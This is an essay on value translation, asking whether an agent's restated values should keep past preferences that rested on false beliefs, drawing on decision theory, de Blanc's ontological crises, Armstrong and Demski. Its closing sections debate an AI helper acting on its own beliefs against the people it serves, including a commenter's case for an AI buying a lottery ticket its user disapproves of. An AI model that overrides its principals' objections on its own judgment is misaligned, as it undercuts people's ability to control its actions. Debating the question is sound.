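# Should Value Translation Preserve Past Preferences That Rested on False Beliefs?

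## World models, utility functions and the question of past preferences

Value translation means restating the values of an agent, whether a person or a machine, in the terms of a new world model. The agent's values are defined in terms of one model, which it then replaces with a better one. A natural check is to compare the restated values with the agent's earlier preferences. But some of those preferences existed only because the old model was wrong. In those cases, agreement with the past might mean that the translation is faithful or that it has preserved an old mistake.

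### How a ranking mixes beliefs with values

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states, objects and laws in terms of which an agent predicts and evaluates outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that expresses how much the agent values it. An act seldom leads to one outcome for certain, so decision theorists combine the two in a quantity called expected utility. For each outcome that an act might have, take its probability given the act, multiply by its utility, and add up the results:

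$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

On the standard theory, a rational agent ranks its acts by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and the utilities represent its values.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows how a world model and a utility function together determine a choice. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the chance of rain falls to 0.2, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella rises to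 8, so the walker leaves it, although they care about dry clothes and free hands as much as before.

A change in values can produce the same flip. If the chance of rain is again 0.6 but the utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has one of 4.4. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between their utilities have changed.

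A ranking of acts therefore depends on both beliefs and desires. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, separates them by giving each its own objects. Beliefs attach to states, the features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, and desires attach to outcomes, the good or bad happenings that matter to it. An act is a rule that pairs each state with an outcome. In these terms, a past ranking (an ordering of options that the agent held, or revealed by choice, before its world model changed) will often be an ordering of acts, and so will already reflect the agent's beliefs at the time.

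### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the problem with an example. Exactly one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and believes it is in box A, so he asks Yudkowsky for box A. Yudkowsky wants to help and knows the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky could help Fred by advising him to ask for box B, opening both boxes so Fred can look, or simply handing him box B. He could also destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond from box B into box A, or let Fred go wrong so that he learns to choose boxes with more care. Yudkowsky will not just reply that Fred chose box A and got box A, so there is no problem.

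He gives four statements of what the problem is:

- Fred is disappointed when he opens box A, and would have been happier opening box B.
- If Fred takes A he will predictably look back and wish he had taken B, whereas if he takes B he will be satisfied with his choice.
- Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and chose A only because he guessed that A was that box.
- If Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen B.

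These are different claims. Fred's later feelings are one thing, the content of his desire when he asked is another, and what he would have chosen with a true belief is a third. In so small a case they all favour box B. (Yudkowsky goes on to develop the last of them into a theory of what people would want if they knew more.)

When asked, Fred has at least two preferences. He prefers box A to box B, and he prefers having the diamond to not having it. Suppose a translator has to describe Fred's values for use with a corrected picture of the world, in which the diamond is in box B. Keeping his preference for box A would lose him the diamond, while keeping his preference for the diamond would reverse his ranking of the boxes. The translator cannot satisfy both by moving the diamond into box A, because translation changes only the description of Fred's values. Which of the two preferences should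 a faithful translation keep?

Most readers will quickly say that Fred wants the diamond. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that people skip the step of imagining him and just say that Fred wants box B. But the story also specifies that Fred is after the diamond and has no fondness for box A itself. In a less tidy version, Fred adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky says only that this Fred's will on the matter is "muddled".

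### Why ordinary learning raises no puzzle

Correcting Fred's mistake in Yudkowsky's example requires no value translation. Let *p* be Fred's confidence that the diamond is in A, and give the diamond utility 1 and an empty box utility 0. Asking for A then has expected utility *p*, and asking for B has 1 − *p*. Fred first asks for A because *p* is above one half. When he looks inside the boxes, *p* drops to 0 and he asks for B, but his utilities stay the same.

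The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the same point with higher stakes. Someone's sister has pneumonia. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. If her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it. If her sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the expected utility the sibling assigns to giving the drug would fall sharply, but the utilities of her living and dying would not change.

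In Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, each possible world (a complete way things could be) has a utility that never changes. The utility of anything less specific, such as "I take box A", is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. When the agent accepts a new fact, these probabilities change, and every ranking except that of whole worlds can change with them.

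People who use such a model have no reason to ask whether to preserve the agent's old ranking of acts. That ranking was correct given the agent's beliefs at the time, and it is discarded when those beliefs are. Whatever the agent cared about remains in the utilities of the worlds.

The arrangement depends on the strong assumption that the model contained every relevant possibility from the start. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe that most models of rational action make this assumption. Such models take all states and actions as given in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do. Cadilhac and colleagues drop the assumption in their own model because preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light.

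### What happens when the model itself goes

A utility function takes the states or objects of a particular world model as its inputs. If a new model contains no such states or objects, the function has nothing to evaluate, and the agent cannot compare its options until someone or some procedure supplies new inputs. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, in which the original goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology". His example is an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it represents through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, how it should score a state is no longer obvious.

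In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2012) gives a more everyday example. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house, and its goals refer to everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, so it returns an error and the robot crashes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) raises the possibility that, when an agent learns its own model of the environment, the designer's specification of the valued objects may match nothing in that model. The agent then fails or keeps searching for a match.

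De Blanc's remedy is to evaluate new states by mapping them back to old ones. If *U* is the old utility function and φ is the map, a new state gets the utility that *U* gives to the old state φ assigns to it. φ can also assign a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, in which case the new state gets the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model can be used in place of the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree, after translation, on what the agent will see. He measures the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions,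 and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, stays put if it tries to step past an end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the second and fourth squares to the old second and third. It splits the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end gets utility 1 and every other square gets 0, which he thinks is the intuitive result. He calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones.

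De Blanc's corridor example raises the problem of past preferences, though de Blanc does not develop it. In the four-square model, an agent at the left end prefers the plan "step right three times", which reaches the goal, to "step left three times", which leaves it where it started. In the five-square model, three steps right end one square short of the right end. The translated utility function gives both plans 0, so the agent loses its old preference. De Blanc mentions another answer, that the agent should stand one step from the right end because the corridor is longer than expected, but says that it stretches plausibility. That answer would have preserved the old preference. While the agent believed the corridor had four squares, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" named the same square, so it never had occasion to choose between them.

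### When the error sits inside the outcomes

In ordinary learning, an agent keeps the utilities of outcomes fixed and works out the value of everything else from them. This may not work after the agent changes its world model, because the descriptions of the outcomes can contain the old model's error.

Savage's theory gives one reason to expect this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an outcome in that theory has to include everything that matters to its value. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is incomplete, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". A full description of an outcome therefore includes many facts about how the world is structured, and an agent with a mistaken world model will include its mistakes in its descriptions of outcomes.

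Suppose we change Fred's story so that his world model has no room for doubt about the boxes. In this model, A is by definition the box with the diamond, and there are only two outcomes, "Fred has A", with utility 1, and "Fred has B", with utility 0. He then adopts a better model, in which a box's contents are separate from its label, and learns that the diamond is in B. The new model contains the state "Fred has A, and it is empty". This state resembles the old outcome "Fred has A" because he has the same box, and the old outcome "Fred has B" because he has no diamond. Under a map that matches outcomes by box, Fred should ask for A, while under one that matches them by diamond, he should ask for B. De Blanc's formula works equally well with either map. His criterion for choosing the map does not obviously settle the matter, since it counts both what follows from reaching for a box, which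 favours matching by box, and what Fred sees when he opens it, which favours matching by diamond.

Not every change of model has this feature. The robot's coins are still in the house after the upgrade, and the new physics only describes them in more detail. One commenter on Wei Dai's post said the problem is far harder when something in the old model turns out not to be real than when it turns out not to be fundamental. The human example in LessWrong's short entry on ontological crises, a believer losing faith in God, is one of the harder cases. Wei Dai doubts that it is much of a crisis, because he thinks a world of people and matter without gods is not very different from the same world with them. He may be right about how much of the model changes, but that does not settle what happens to a preference for God's approval.

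### The preservation test and two answers to it

The preservation test requires translated values to agree, in some stated sense, with past rankings. Another commenter on Wei Dai's post proposed an informal version for the robot, in which it should still gather change in the environment it came from, whatever its new utility function looks like. He added that this leaves much undetermined. Exact versions differ over which rankings count and how closely the new values must match them.

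The test seems sensible for the coin robot because its preference for picking up coins didn't depend on coins being fundamental. But Fred's ranking of the boxes did depend on an error, which a translation can handle in two ways.

Reproducing a past preference means keeping the old ranking of options even though the belief behind it has proved false. The translated Fred still ranks box A above box B, and the corridor agent still prefers three steps right to three steps left. A translator that does this needs a record of the old rankings and some way to recognise the old options in the new model.

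Correcting means replacing a past ranking with the one the agent's values support once the false belief is gone. The translated Fred ranks B above A, and the corridor agent takes a fourth step. To do this, a translator must also know which belief was false, which rankings depended on it, and what the agent valued apart from it.

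## How a preference can rest on a false belief

David Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that passions, which include desires, hopes and fears, can be unreasonable in only two senses. A passion may rest on a false belief that something exists, or we may act on it by choosing means that will not achieve our end, because we have misjudged causes and effects. Otherwise, Hume thinks, no passion is contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

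Hume argues that a passion does not represent anything. Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five foot high, so it cannot misrepresent anything. Only judgements can be false. A passion can therefore be at fault only through an accompanying judgement, and even then, he adds, the fault strictly lies in the judgement.

Hume also claims that a passion gives way as soon as the person sees the mistake. Someone may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but the longing stops if he is convinced otherwise. Similarly, if he wills an action only as a means to an end, he becomes indifferent to it once he finds that it does not produce that end. If this were always so, correcting a past ranking would be as easy as telling the agent the truth and recording whatever preferences were left.

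Hume's fruit exists, and the mistake is about what it is like, so the case does not fit neatly under the supposition that a non-existent thing exists. Some preferences also remain after the person has recognized the error that produced them. It therefore helps to distinguish four relations between a preference and an error: a false belief about means, a false belief about what the object is, a presupposition that something exists, and an error that caused the preference but no longer supports it.

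### False beliefs about means

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, imagines that he falsely believes his hotel is on fire and jumps into the canal. Given what he believes, jumping may be rational. But he has no reason to jump, because on Parfit's view facts provide reasons and there is no fire. His belief supplies only a motivating reason, which explains why he jumped, and not a normative reason, which would count in favour of jumping.

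The jumper presumably has a final desire to stay alive and an instrumental desire to jump. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, illustrates the difference with someone who wants to turn on a CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies. His desire to hear the band is final (Heathwood calls it "basic"). His desire to turn on the player depends on that final desire and on a belief about what the player will do. When the jumper learns that there is no fire, he loses his desire to jump but keeps his desire to live.

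Richard Chappell (2008), in *Theorizing About Desire*, doubts that there is much point in counting instrumental wants like these as desires at all, and thinks only ultimate desires are philosophically interesting. That may be right for a theory of what makes a life go well. But someone translating an agent's values has to work from past rankings, and many of those will be rankings of means to something else.

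A preference for a means can also be mistaken even when the means works. In another of Heathwood's cases, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Drinking would quench his thirst but also make him ill. Heathwood argues that nothing is wrong with the man's desire to quench his thirst. He compares the man's life if he drinks with his life if he doesn't, stopping both a few minutes later, before any illness sets in. Up to that point, the life in which he drinks is going better. Drinking is bad for him overall because of the later illness. So the man's ranking of drinking above waiting has to change, but his final desire to quench his thirst does not.

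### Gin and petrol

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the petrol in front of him is gin. Suppose he has poured it into a glass with tonic. Does he want to drink what is in the glass?

Williams asks the closely related question of whether a man who wants gin has a reason to drink something he mistakes for gin. It would be very odd to say that he does, and more natural to say that he only thinks so. If he drinks it, we can explain this just as we would if it were gin, by saying that he wanted gin and believed this was gin. Williams doesn't conclude that the man had a reason, because he thinks that talk of reasons concerns an agent's rationality as well as the explanation of what the agent does.

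Williams adopts the rule that a desire gives an agent no reason for an act if the desire exists only because of a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the act would help satisfy it. He points out that his example of a man who mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin can illustrate both conditions. We can say that the man wants to drink what is in the bottle, a desire he has only because he mistakes its contents. Or we can say that he wants to drink gin, a desire that doesn't depend on the mistake, but is wrong to think that drinking from this bottle would satisfy it.

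So he does want to drink what is in the glass on one description of his desire, and does not on the other. For Williams's purposes either description will do, since the man has no reason to drink. A translator needs to be more careful. If the record of the man's preferences says "this bottle above water", correcting reverses the entry. If it says "gin above water", correcting leaves the entry alone and changes only which bottles count as gin. (Fred's request for box A raised the same difficulty.)

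This differs a little from a mistake about means. The hotel guest is wrong about what jumping will cause. The drinker thinks that drinking this stuff *is* drinking gin, not that it will cause him to drink gin. A translator who checked only beliefs about causes and effects could miss the drinker's error.

### Conditional desires

A child wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. There is no Santa, so he will not have one. Has the child failed to get what she wanted?

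Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think the answer is no. *Desires with Presuppositions* (Chappell 2008) explains that, on their view, a desire relates a person to two propositions, the object of the desire and the condition under which it applies. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied or frustrated as usual. If it fails, the desire is cancelled, much as a conditional bet is off when its condition isn't met. The child's desire presupposes that Santa exists. If I want ice cream this evening provided I still feel like it, my desire presupposes that I still will. An unconditional desire has a trivial condition that always holds.

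Presuppositions can concern events as well as people. Parfit says that he might want to hurt someone because he falsely believes that this person has injured him. Chappell (2010), in *Desires Based on False Beliefs*, replies that ordinary vengeful desires are conditional. If we asked the avenger whether he wants the other man to suffer even if someone else caused the injury, he would presumably say no.

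In the simple theory of welfare that Heathwood sets out, a satisfied desire counts for a person in proportion to its intensity, and a frustrated one counts against them by the same amount. Chappell suggests that cancelled desires should count for nothing. Suppose we apply this scoring to the avenger, whose desire that Joe suffer has intensity 5. If the desire is unconditional, Joe's suffering scores +5 and his going unharmed scores −5, whatever Joe did. If it is conditional on Joe's guilt and Joe is innocent, the desire is cancelled and both outcomes score 0. The choice between them then depends on the avenger's other values, which probably include some objection to hurting innocent people.

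It is easy to mistake an unconditional desire for a conditional one. Chappell thinks that someone who wants tea only if there is sugar more plausibly has an unconditional desire for tea and sugar together, since they miss out on something if there is no sugar. His test is whether lacking the object is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view. He also separates cancelled desires from outweighed ones. I may want Bob to be happy, but not if it would take a billion deaths. Even then, I would still want him to be happy and be sorry that he wasn't. A translator should keep the desire about Bob at full strength, since it will matter again whenever his happiness would require less harm.

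A conditional desire is also more than a ranking of outcomes in which the condition holds. In Chappell's example, if you are stuck with a craving for chocolate, it is better to have some than none, but that doesn't necessarily mean you now have any desire for chocolate, even a conditional one. Chappell is unsure what else a conditional desire requires. Bradley replies in the comments that it is something "warmer", like an urge.

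Past rankings may not record that ingredient, which creates a problem for the preservation test. The child ranks a happy Santa above an unhappy one. If her new world model contains no outcomes with Santa in them, no translated ranking can disagree with hers, so any translation would pass. But suppose she also left a mince pie out for him instead of eating it. Leaving out a pie is still possible in the new model, so the test can check whether a translation preserves that preference.

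Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, disputes that desires can be cancelled, arguing that McDaniel and Bradley's cases lose much of their force once we separate several meanings of "satisfied". Suppose Tom wants David Bowie's "Heroes" played at Alice's funeral, but loses the desire when he learns that Alice hated Bowie. Someone then plays the song by accident. What Tom wanted has happened, so in that sense his desire is satisfied, but he no longer has a state of desiring for the song to satisfy. Shaw sees no contradiction here, and so no need for a third status besides satisfied and frustrated. Whichever account is right, a translator who scored outcomes against Tom's old wish would count the accident as a success, though Tom would not.

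### Errors that only caused the preference

Chappell distinguishes false beliefs that are part of what a person desires, or that the desire presupposes, from those that merely caused the desire. He illustrates the second kind by changing the revenge story. The man came to want Joe to suffer because he thought Joe had injured him, but he now wants Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent. Chappell finds such a person very strange, but he thinks that anyone who bases reasons on desires has to accept this desire as it stands, even though a mistake caused it.

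In a milder case, a woman takes up green tea because she has read that it prevents colds. Five years later she learns that it doesn't, but she keeps drinking it because she has come to like the taste. Heathwood discusses a similar case, in which a man wants a haircutting gadget only because of late-night advertising. If the man is glad when it arrives and remains satisfied with it, Heathwood says, he is better off for having it, so an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective.

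Chappell uses the distinction to argue that desires based on false beliefs give us no reason to base a theory of reasons on informed desires instead of actual ones. If the belief affects what would satisfy the desire, hurting an innocent Joe already fails to satisfy it. If the belief merely causes the desire, it is unclear why the belief should have any rational significance.

I think this argument is good where the content of the desire is clear, but often it may not be. Chappell mentions Liz Harman's suggestion that a child's wish to be a fireman is unconditional but not carefully thought through, because the child assumes they will still want the job as an adult. Chappell prefers to treat the wish as conditional, since that neatly explains why an adult who has lost interest is no worse off. That gives a theorist a reason to prefer one description, but it is weak evidence of what the child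 had in mind. If the child never considered whether they might lose interest, a translator may have to add a condition that the child never had.

### Two tests of dependence

We could test whether a preference depends on a belief by asking whether the agent would lose the preference if they no longer held the belief. We could also ask whether the agent would cite the belief as their reason. Both tests give the expected answer for the hotel guest. He would stay in his room if he knew there wasn't a fire, and he would say that he was jumping because of the fire.

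The result of the lapse test can depend on what replaces the false belief. Suppose the guest would lose 5 units of utility by getting soaked and 100 by staying in a burning hotel. He should jump whenever he thinks the chance of fire is above 0.05. If we only lower his estimate to 0.2, he will still jump. To find out whether his preference depends on the error, we have to give him the truth, or at least the new model's estimate.

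Two beliefs can also each be enough to sustain the same preference. A villager who avoids a well because he thinks it is both poisoned and cursed will still avoid it if we talk him out of only one of these beliefs. Testing one belief at a time would make his preference look independent of both.

The two tests can disagree. In another of Chappell's examples, he imagines having a brain implant that would give him a brute desire to eat grass if he learned about plant biology. His present food preferences depend on his ignorance of plant biology, in the sense that he would lose them if he learned some. But he would never give that ignorance as a reason for eating as he does, and he says that the dependence has no significance for what he should now eat. If we used the lapse test alone, we would wrongly conclude that his preferences rest on an error, when learning plant biology would only trigger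 the implant.

The green tea drinker is the reverse case. She might well have said at first that she drank it to prevent colds, but her preference remained after she learned that it doesn't. The same could happen if she had never come to like the taste and drank it only out of habit. By the lapse test, the preference is belief-independent in both versions. Still, there seems to be less reason to preserve it in the second, where she gets nothing from the tea.

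The reason test can also miss presuppositions, because people seldom mention what they take for granted. If we asked the child why she wants Santa to have a nice Christmas, she would probably say that he is kind or works hard, not that he exists. Chappell's question to the avenger works better here, because the agent has to consider directly whether the desire also covers the case in which the belief is false.

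Agents can also be wrong about their own reasons. Williams allows that someone may not know part of what motivates them, and may falsely believe they have a reason to do something. So I would trust neither test on its own. The case for correcting a preference is clearest when it would lapse without the false belief and the agent also treats that belief as a reason for it. If the preference would lapse but the agent doesn't cite the belief, we should check for an unspoken presupposition before concluding that the belief merely triggered the preference. If the agent cites the belief but the preference would survive without it, we need to find out what else sustains it.

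### Preferences about one's own beliefs

A preference can involve a belief without resting on it. For example, a religious believer may want to keep her faith. She is comparing outcomes in which she believes with outcomes in which she does not, and both are possible whether or not God exists. If she values her faith for the comfort and company it brings, her preference need not involve a mistake, even if the faith itself is false. But if she wants to keep believing only because she thinks God would punish her for stopping, and there is no God, her preference rests on a false belief about means.

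The lapse test is awkward to apply here because the belief it takes away, her faith in God, is also what she wants to keep. She might lose her faith and still wish she had it.

Wanting one's beliefs to be true is a further preference, and it is surprisingly hard to state. *A Puzzle About Desire* considers an ideally rational agent who knows what she believes. For any proposition she considers, she wants to believe it only if it is true. She also follows the rule that if she wants "if P then Q" to be true, and knows that P, she wants Q. Now suppose she believes it will rain on her wedding day. She knows that she believes this, and she wants it to be true if she believes it. By the rule, she wants rain. The same reasoning would make her want everything she believes, including what she dreads. At least one of these plausible principles must be revised, and the paper finds no fully convincing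 way to do so. In practice, a translator should not treat an agent's wish to be right about something as a wish for the thing itself.

### What the two policies do in each case

The table applies reproducing and correcting to one example of each relation, after the agent has learned the truth.

| Relation to the error | Example | Reproducing | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about means | Jumping into a canal to escape a fire that does not exist | Still ranks jumping above staying in the room | Ranks staying above jumping; the desire to live is unchanged |
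| False belief about what the object is | Taking petrol for gin | Still ranks drinking from this bottle above leaving it | Ranks leaving it above drinking it; the desire for gin is unchanged |
| Presupposition that something exists | Leaving out a mince pie for Santa | Still ranks leaving the pie out above eating it | The wish about Santa favours neither option; other desires decide |
| Error that caused the preference but no longer supports it | Taking up green tea to prevent colds, then coming to like it | Still ranks drinking the tea above going without | Gives the same ranking, because she now likes the taste |

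## Reproducing past rankings: what it requires and the arguments for it

Reproducing the hotel guest's past ranking would make him jump into a canal to escape a fire that does not exist, which hardly anyone would defend. But the preservation test could require new values to agree with past rankings even after the agent has adopted its new beliefs, only when its old beliefs are restored, or only on rankings that the change of belief doesn't affect. The arguments for reproducing past rankings support some of these versions much better than others.

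### Three versions of the test

In the earlier example of Fred and his boxes, the diamond is still worth 1 to him and an empty box 0. Under his old model, the diamond was in A with probability 0.8, so he ranked asking for A (expected utility 0.8) above asking for B (0.2). Under his new model, it is in B with probability 0.95.

Suppose the translator is unsure whether Fred also cares about box A itself. Let *v* be the extra utility he gets from having that box, whatever is in it.

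The *same-choice version* of the test requires Fred to make his old choice when he acts on his new values and new beliefs. Asking for A is now worth 0.05 + *v*, and asking for B is worth 0.95, so Fred asks for A only if *v* is above 0.9. He therefore has to value box A itself nearly as much as the diamond he originally wanted.

Fred's translated values must also favour box A more strongly as he becomes surer that he was wrong. If, under the new model, the diamond is in B with probability *q*, asking for A is worth (1 − *q*) + *v* and asking for B is worth *q*, so *v* must be above 2*q* − 1 for him to prefer asking for A. When *q* is 0.6, *v* must be above 0.2, and when *q* is 0.99, it must be above 0.98.

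This can conflict with his other past rankings. Suppose Fred once had to choose between the same two boxes when he knew that both were empty, and didn't mind which he got. Preserving that indifference requires *v* to be 0, so *v* can't also be above 0.9. The translator could avoid this conflict by giving Fred the extra utility only when he takes the box in which his old model would have expected a diamond. But then the new utility function would contain a copy of the old model's opinions, and Fred's choices would still depend on a theory he has given up.

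The *old-beliefs version* requires that the new values, combined with the old beliefs, lead to the old choice. Under those beliefs, asking for A is worth 0.8 + *v* and asking for B is worth 0.2, so *v* only has to be above −0.6. If Fred cares only about the diamond, his *v* is 0 and he meets this requirement. He still asks for B when he acts on his new beliefs.

The old-beliefs version allows Fred to switch but doesn't require it. A Fred whose *v* is 0.95 also satisfies it and keeps asking for A, as does a Fred who is indifferent to diamonds and slightly fond of box A. One choice between two boxes is very weak evidence of what he values, and a longer record of choices might not settle the question.

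The *unaffected-rankings version* requires agreement only with rankings that no corrected belief affects. If Fred cares only about the diamond, this version excludes his ranking of A above B, because the correction reverses it. It keeps his preference for having a diamond over not having one. It would also keep a past preference for box A over an empty tin, because A is still the better bet even though its probability of holding the diamond has fallen from 0.8 to 0.05.

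| Version of the test | Beliefs used to check the new values | What Fred's ranking of A above B requires |
|---|---|---|
| Same-choice | New | *v* above 0.9; he must still ask for A |
| Old-beliefs | Old | *v* above −0.6; he may switch to B |
| Unaffected-rankings | Either, since the ranking must hold under both | Nothing, if he cares only about the diamond |

To apply the unaffected-rankings version, though, the translator must already know a good deal about Fred's values. If *v* were 0.95, Fred would rank A above B under either model, and the test would have to count that ranking. The translator therefore can't use the test to discover *v*, because deciding which rankings belong in the test requires knowing *v*.

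The old-beliefs version has a different difficulty. Fred's old beliefs are easy to restore because his two models describe the same possibilities and differ only in the probabilities they assign. After a deeper change, the new model may be unable to express the old beliefs, in which case someone must translate them too before the new values can use them.

De Blanc's proposed method for ontological crises supplies such a translation, though he did not design it to test preservation. He wanted the map between two models to depend only on their structure, and his criterion does not refer to the agent's utility function or past choices. But his maps run in both directions, so we can predict an outcome in the old model, map it to the new one, and see what utility it has there.

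In de Blanc's corridor example, each end of the old corridor maps to the same end of the new one. With its old beliefs restored, the agent would therefore still expect three steps right to reach the goal, and would prefer them to three steps left. Translating the utilities to the new states and back gives the four old squares 0, 0, 0.001 and 1, almost exactly their original values. It seems right that de Blanc's translation passes the old-beliefs version here but fails the same-choice version, since both plans miss the goal in the longer corridor.

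### Replaying past behaviour

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, has suggested using an agent's past choices directly. He imagines an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible, believes something like ancient Greek science, and spends its time accumulating shiny crystals. Then it learns quantum physics, and its old idea of a diamond no longer makes sense.

Armstrong proposes that the agent replay its earlier behaviour and ask what utility function, stated in terms of the quantum world, could explain it. This borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers what an agent values by watching it behave, except that here the agent would apply the method to its own past. Armstrong hoped this would usefully extend the original motivation to the new setting, and thought it would at least guarantee similar behaviour in similar circumstances. He also saw difficulties,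 above all that an agent that understands quantum physics knows many more ways to affect the world than its earlier self did.

The proposal is attractive because nobody has to say in advance which old concept corresponds to which new one. If the agent spent years picking up crystals, a function that gives crystals no value will explain the record badly. But in the diamond case, the result depends on which beliefs the agent attributes to its past self. If Fred replays his request for A and explains it with his new probabilities, he will conclude that he values box A by more than 0.9, whereas with his old probabilities he can conclude that he wanted the diamond.

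Armstrong describes the task as fitting a quantum-aware utility function to the decisions of a being that was not quantum-aware, so he presumably wants the past self's ignorance taken into account. A reader objected that the agent would then need a model of how its past self went wrong. Those errors will be strangely correlated, and explaining them will probably require describing the old ontology and how it relates to the agent's goals in the new one, which is the same translation problem the agent started with.

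Suppose the crystal collector could not tell rock crystal from diamond, and picked up all ten pieces of rock crystal it came across. If the replay models the past self's errors as random slips, occurring say 5 per cent of the time, the probability of ten slips out of ten is about one in ten trillion. The inferred values will then include rock crystal. To avoid that result, the replay has to include the hypothesis that rock crystal and diamond were one kind of thing in the old model, and that the agent wanted only the diamonds. This leaves open what made it true that the agent wanted only the diamonds.

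Armstrong answered that he hoped for at least some gain, an extension of the old preferences instead of just a direct translation into the old ontology. This modest reply does not answer the objection. Past choices could still help where they distinguish between two candidate translations that fit the old model equally well. For instance, if the collector used to throw away crystals that scratched too easily, that is some evidence that it never wanted rock crystal. Replaying the agent's choices will not help where the old model gave it no occasion to choose between the candidates.

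### Demski's case for acting on someone else's beliefs

Abram Demski, in *Policy Alignment*, gives a more direct argument for respecting preferences together with the beliefs behind them. He is concerned with a machine that helps a person, and he asks whether it should combine the person's values with its own, possibly better, beliefs. Many people take it for granted that it should. Demski argues that it should not, in roughly these steps:

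1. If we set aside irrationality and limits on thinking, what someone wants from a helper is that it do the things they prefer it to do.
2. What a rational person prefers the helper to do depends on their probabilities and utilities together.
3. A helper that replaces the person's probabilities with its own will sometimes do things the person would not want it to do.
4. So a helper that is fully on the person's side should rank its actions by the person's probabilities as well as by their utilities.

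In Demski's notation, $P_H$ and $U_H$ are the human's probability and utility functions, $S$ is the set of complete states of the world, and $R(e)=a_i$ is the proposition that the robot takes action $a_i$ when it has evidence $e$. The human would like the robot to choose

$$\arg\max_{a_i} \sum_{s \in S} P_H(s \mid R(e)=a_i)\, U_H(s)$$

This is the expected-utility formula, applied to the robot's action from the human's point of view. A value learner, the kind of helper Demski opposes, uses the same formula with its own probabilities $P_R$ in place of $P_H$. The two helpers agree whenever the same action has the highest expected utility under both $P_H$ and $P_R$.

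Demski's motivation is partly practical. He cites Armstrong's finding that we can attribute any values to people if we assume the right kind of irrationality (which is also a problem for the replay proposal). He adds that even a perfectly rational agent's choices don't determine its probabilities and utilities separately, but his helper needs only the combination of the two.

Demski's most persuasive example is a sharp disagreement between a helper and the people it is helping. On the helper's evidence, its plan will very likely turn out well, but the people think it will very likely turn out badly. The helper has to decide before either view can be tested. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and doing nothing 0, and the helper puts the chance of success at 0.9 while the people put it at 0.1. The plan's expected utility is then 0.8 by the helper's probabilities and −0.8 by the people's.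 A value learner would go ahead, but a policy-aligned helper would do nothing, and Demski thinks doing nothing is right.

He concedes that one might doubt this would ever happen, since people want to be involved in big decisions about their future, and a value learner that knew this would arrange for disagreements to surface earlier. He also admits that a policy-aligned helper needs its own beliefs, at least to estimate what the people believe and want, and that those estimates could be wrong. But the helper will not carry out the plan if it knows they would object, whereas the value learner may do so even when it knows this.

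### The winning lottery ticket

A commenter on *Policy Alignment* replied with a case that supports the opposite view, in which an AI knows the winning lottery numbers. The commenter would want it to buy him the ticket, even if he disapproved of the purchase because he didn't know it had the numbers. Ideally the AI would explain first, but in this case it can't. He thinks an AI that knows his utility function serves him well by acting on it. In his view, the reasons for building an AI that does what we'd approve of are practical, since the right utility function would be hard to learn and a mistake could be catastrophic.

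Demski answered that it depends on whether the commenter believes the AI is well calibrated about lottery tickets, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If he does, he will like the policy of letting it buy tickets when it is confident, and a policy-aligned AI will buy the ticket. If he believes it is badly calibrated, he has no reason to want it to buy. It also wouldn't make sense for him to build a machine that ignores his doubts, since people don't want machines to act in ways they have good reason to think unreliable.

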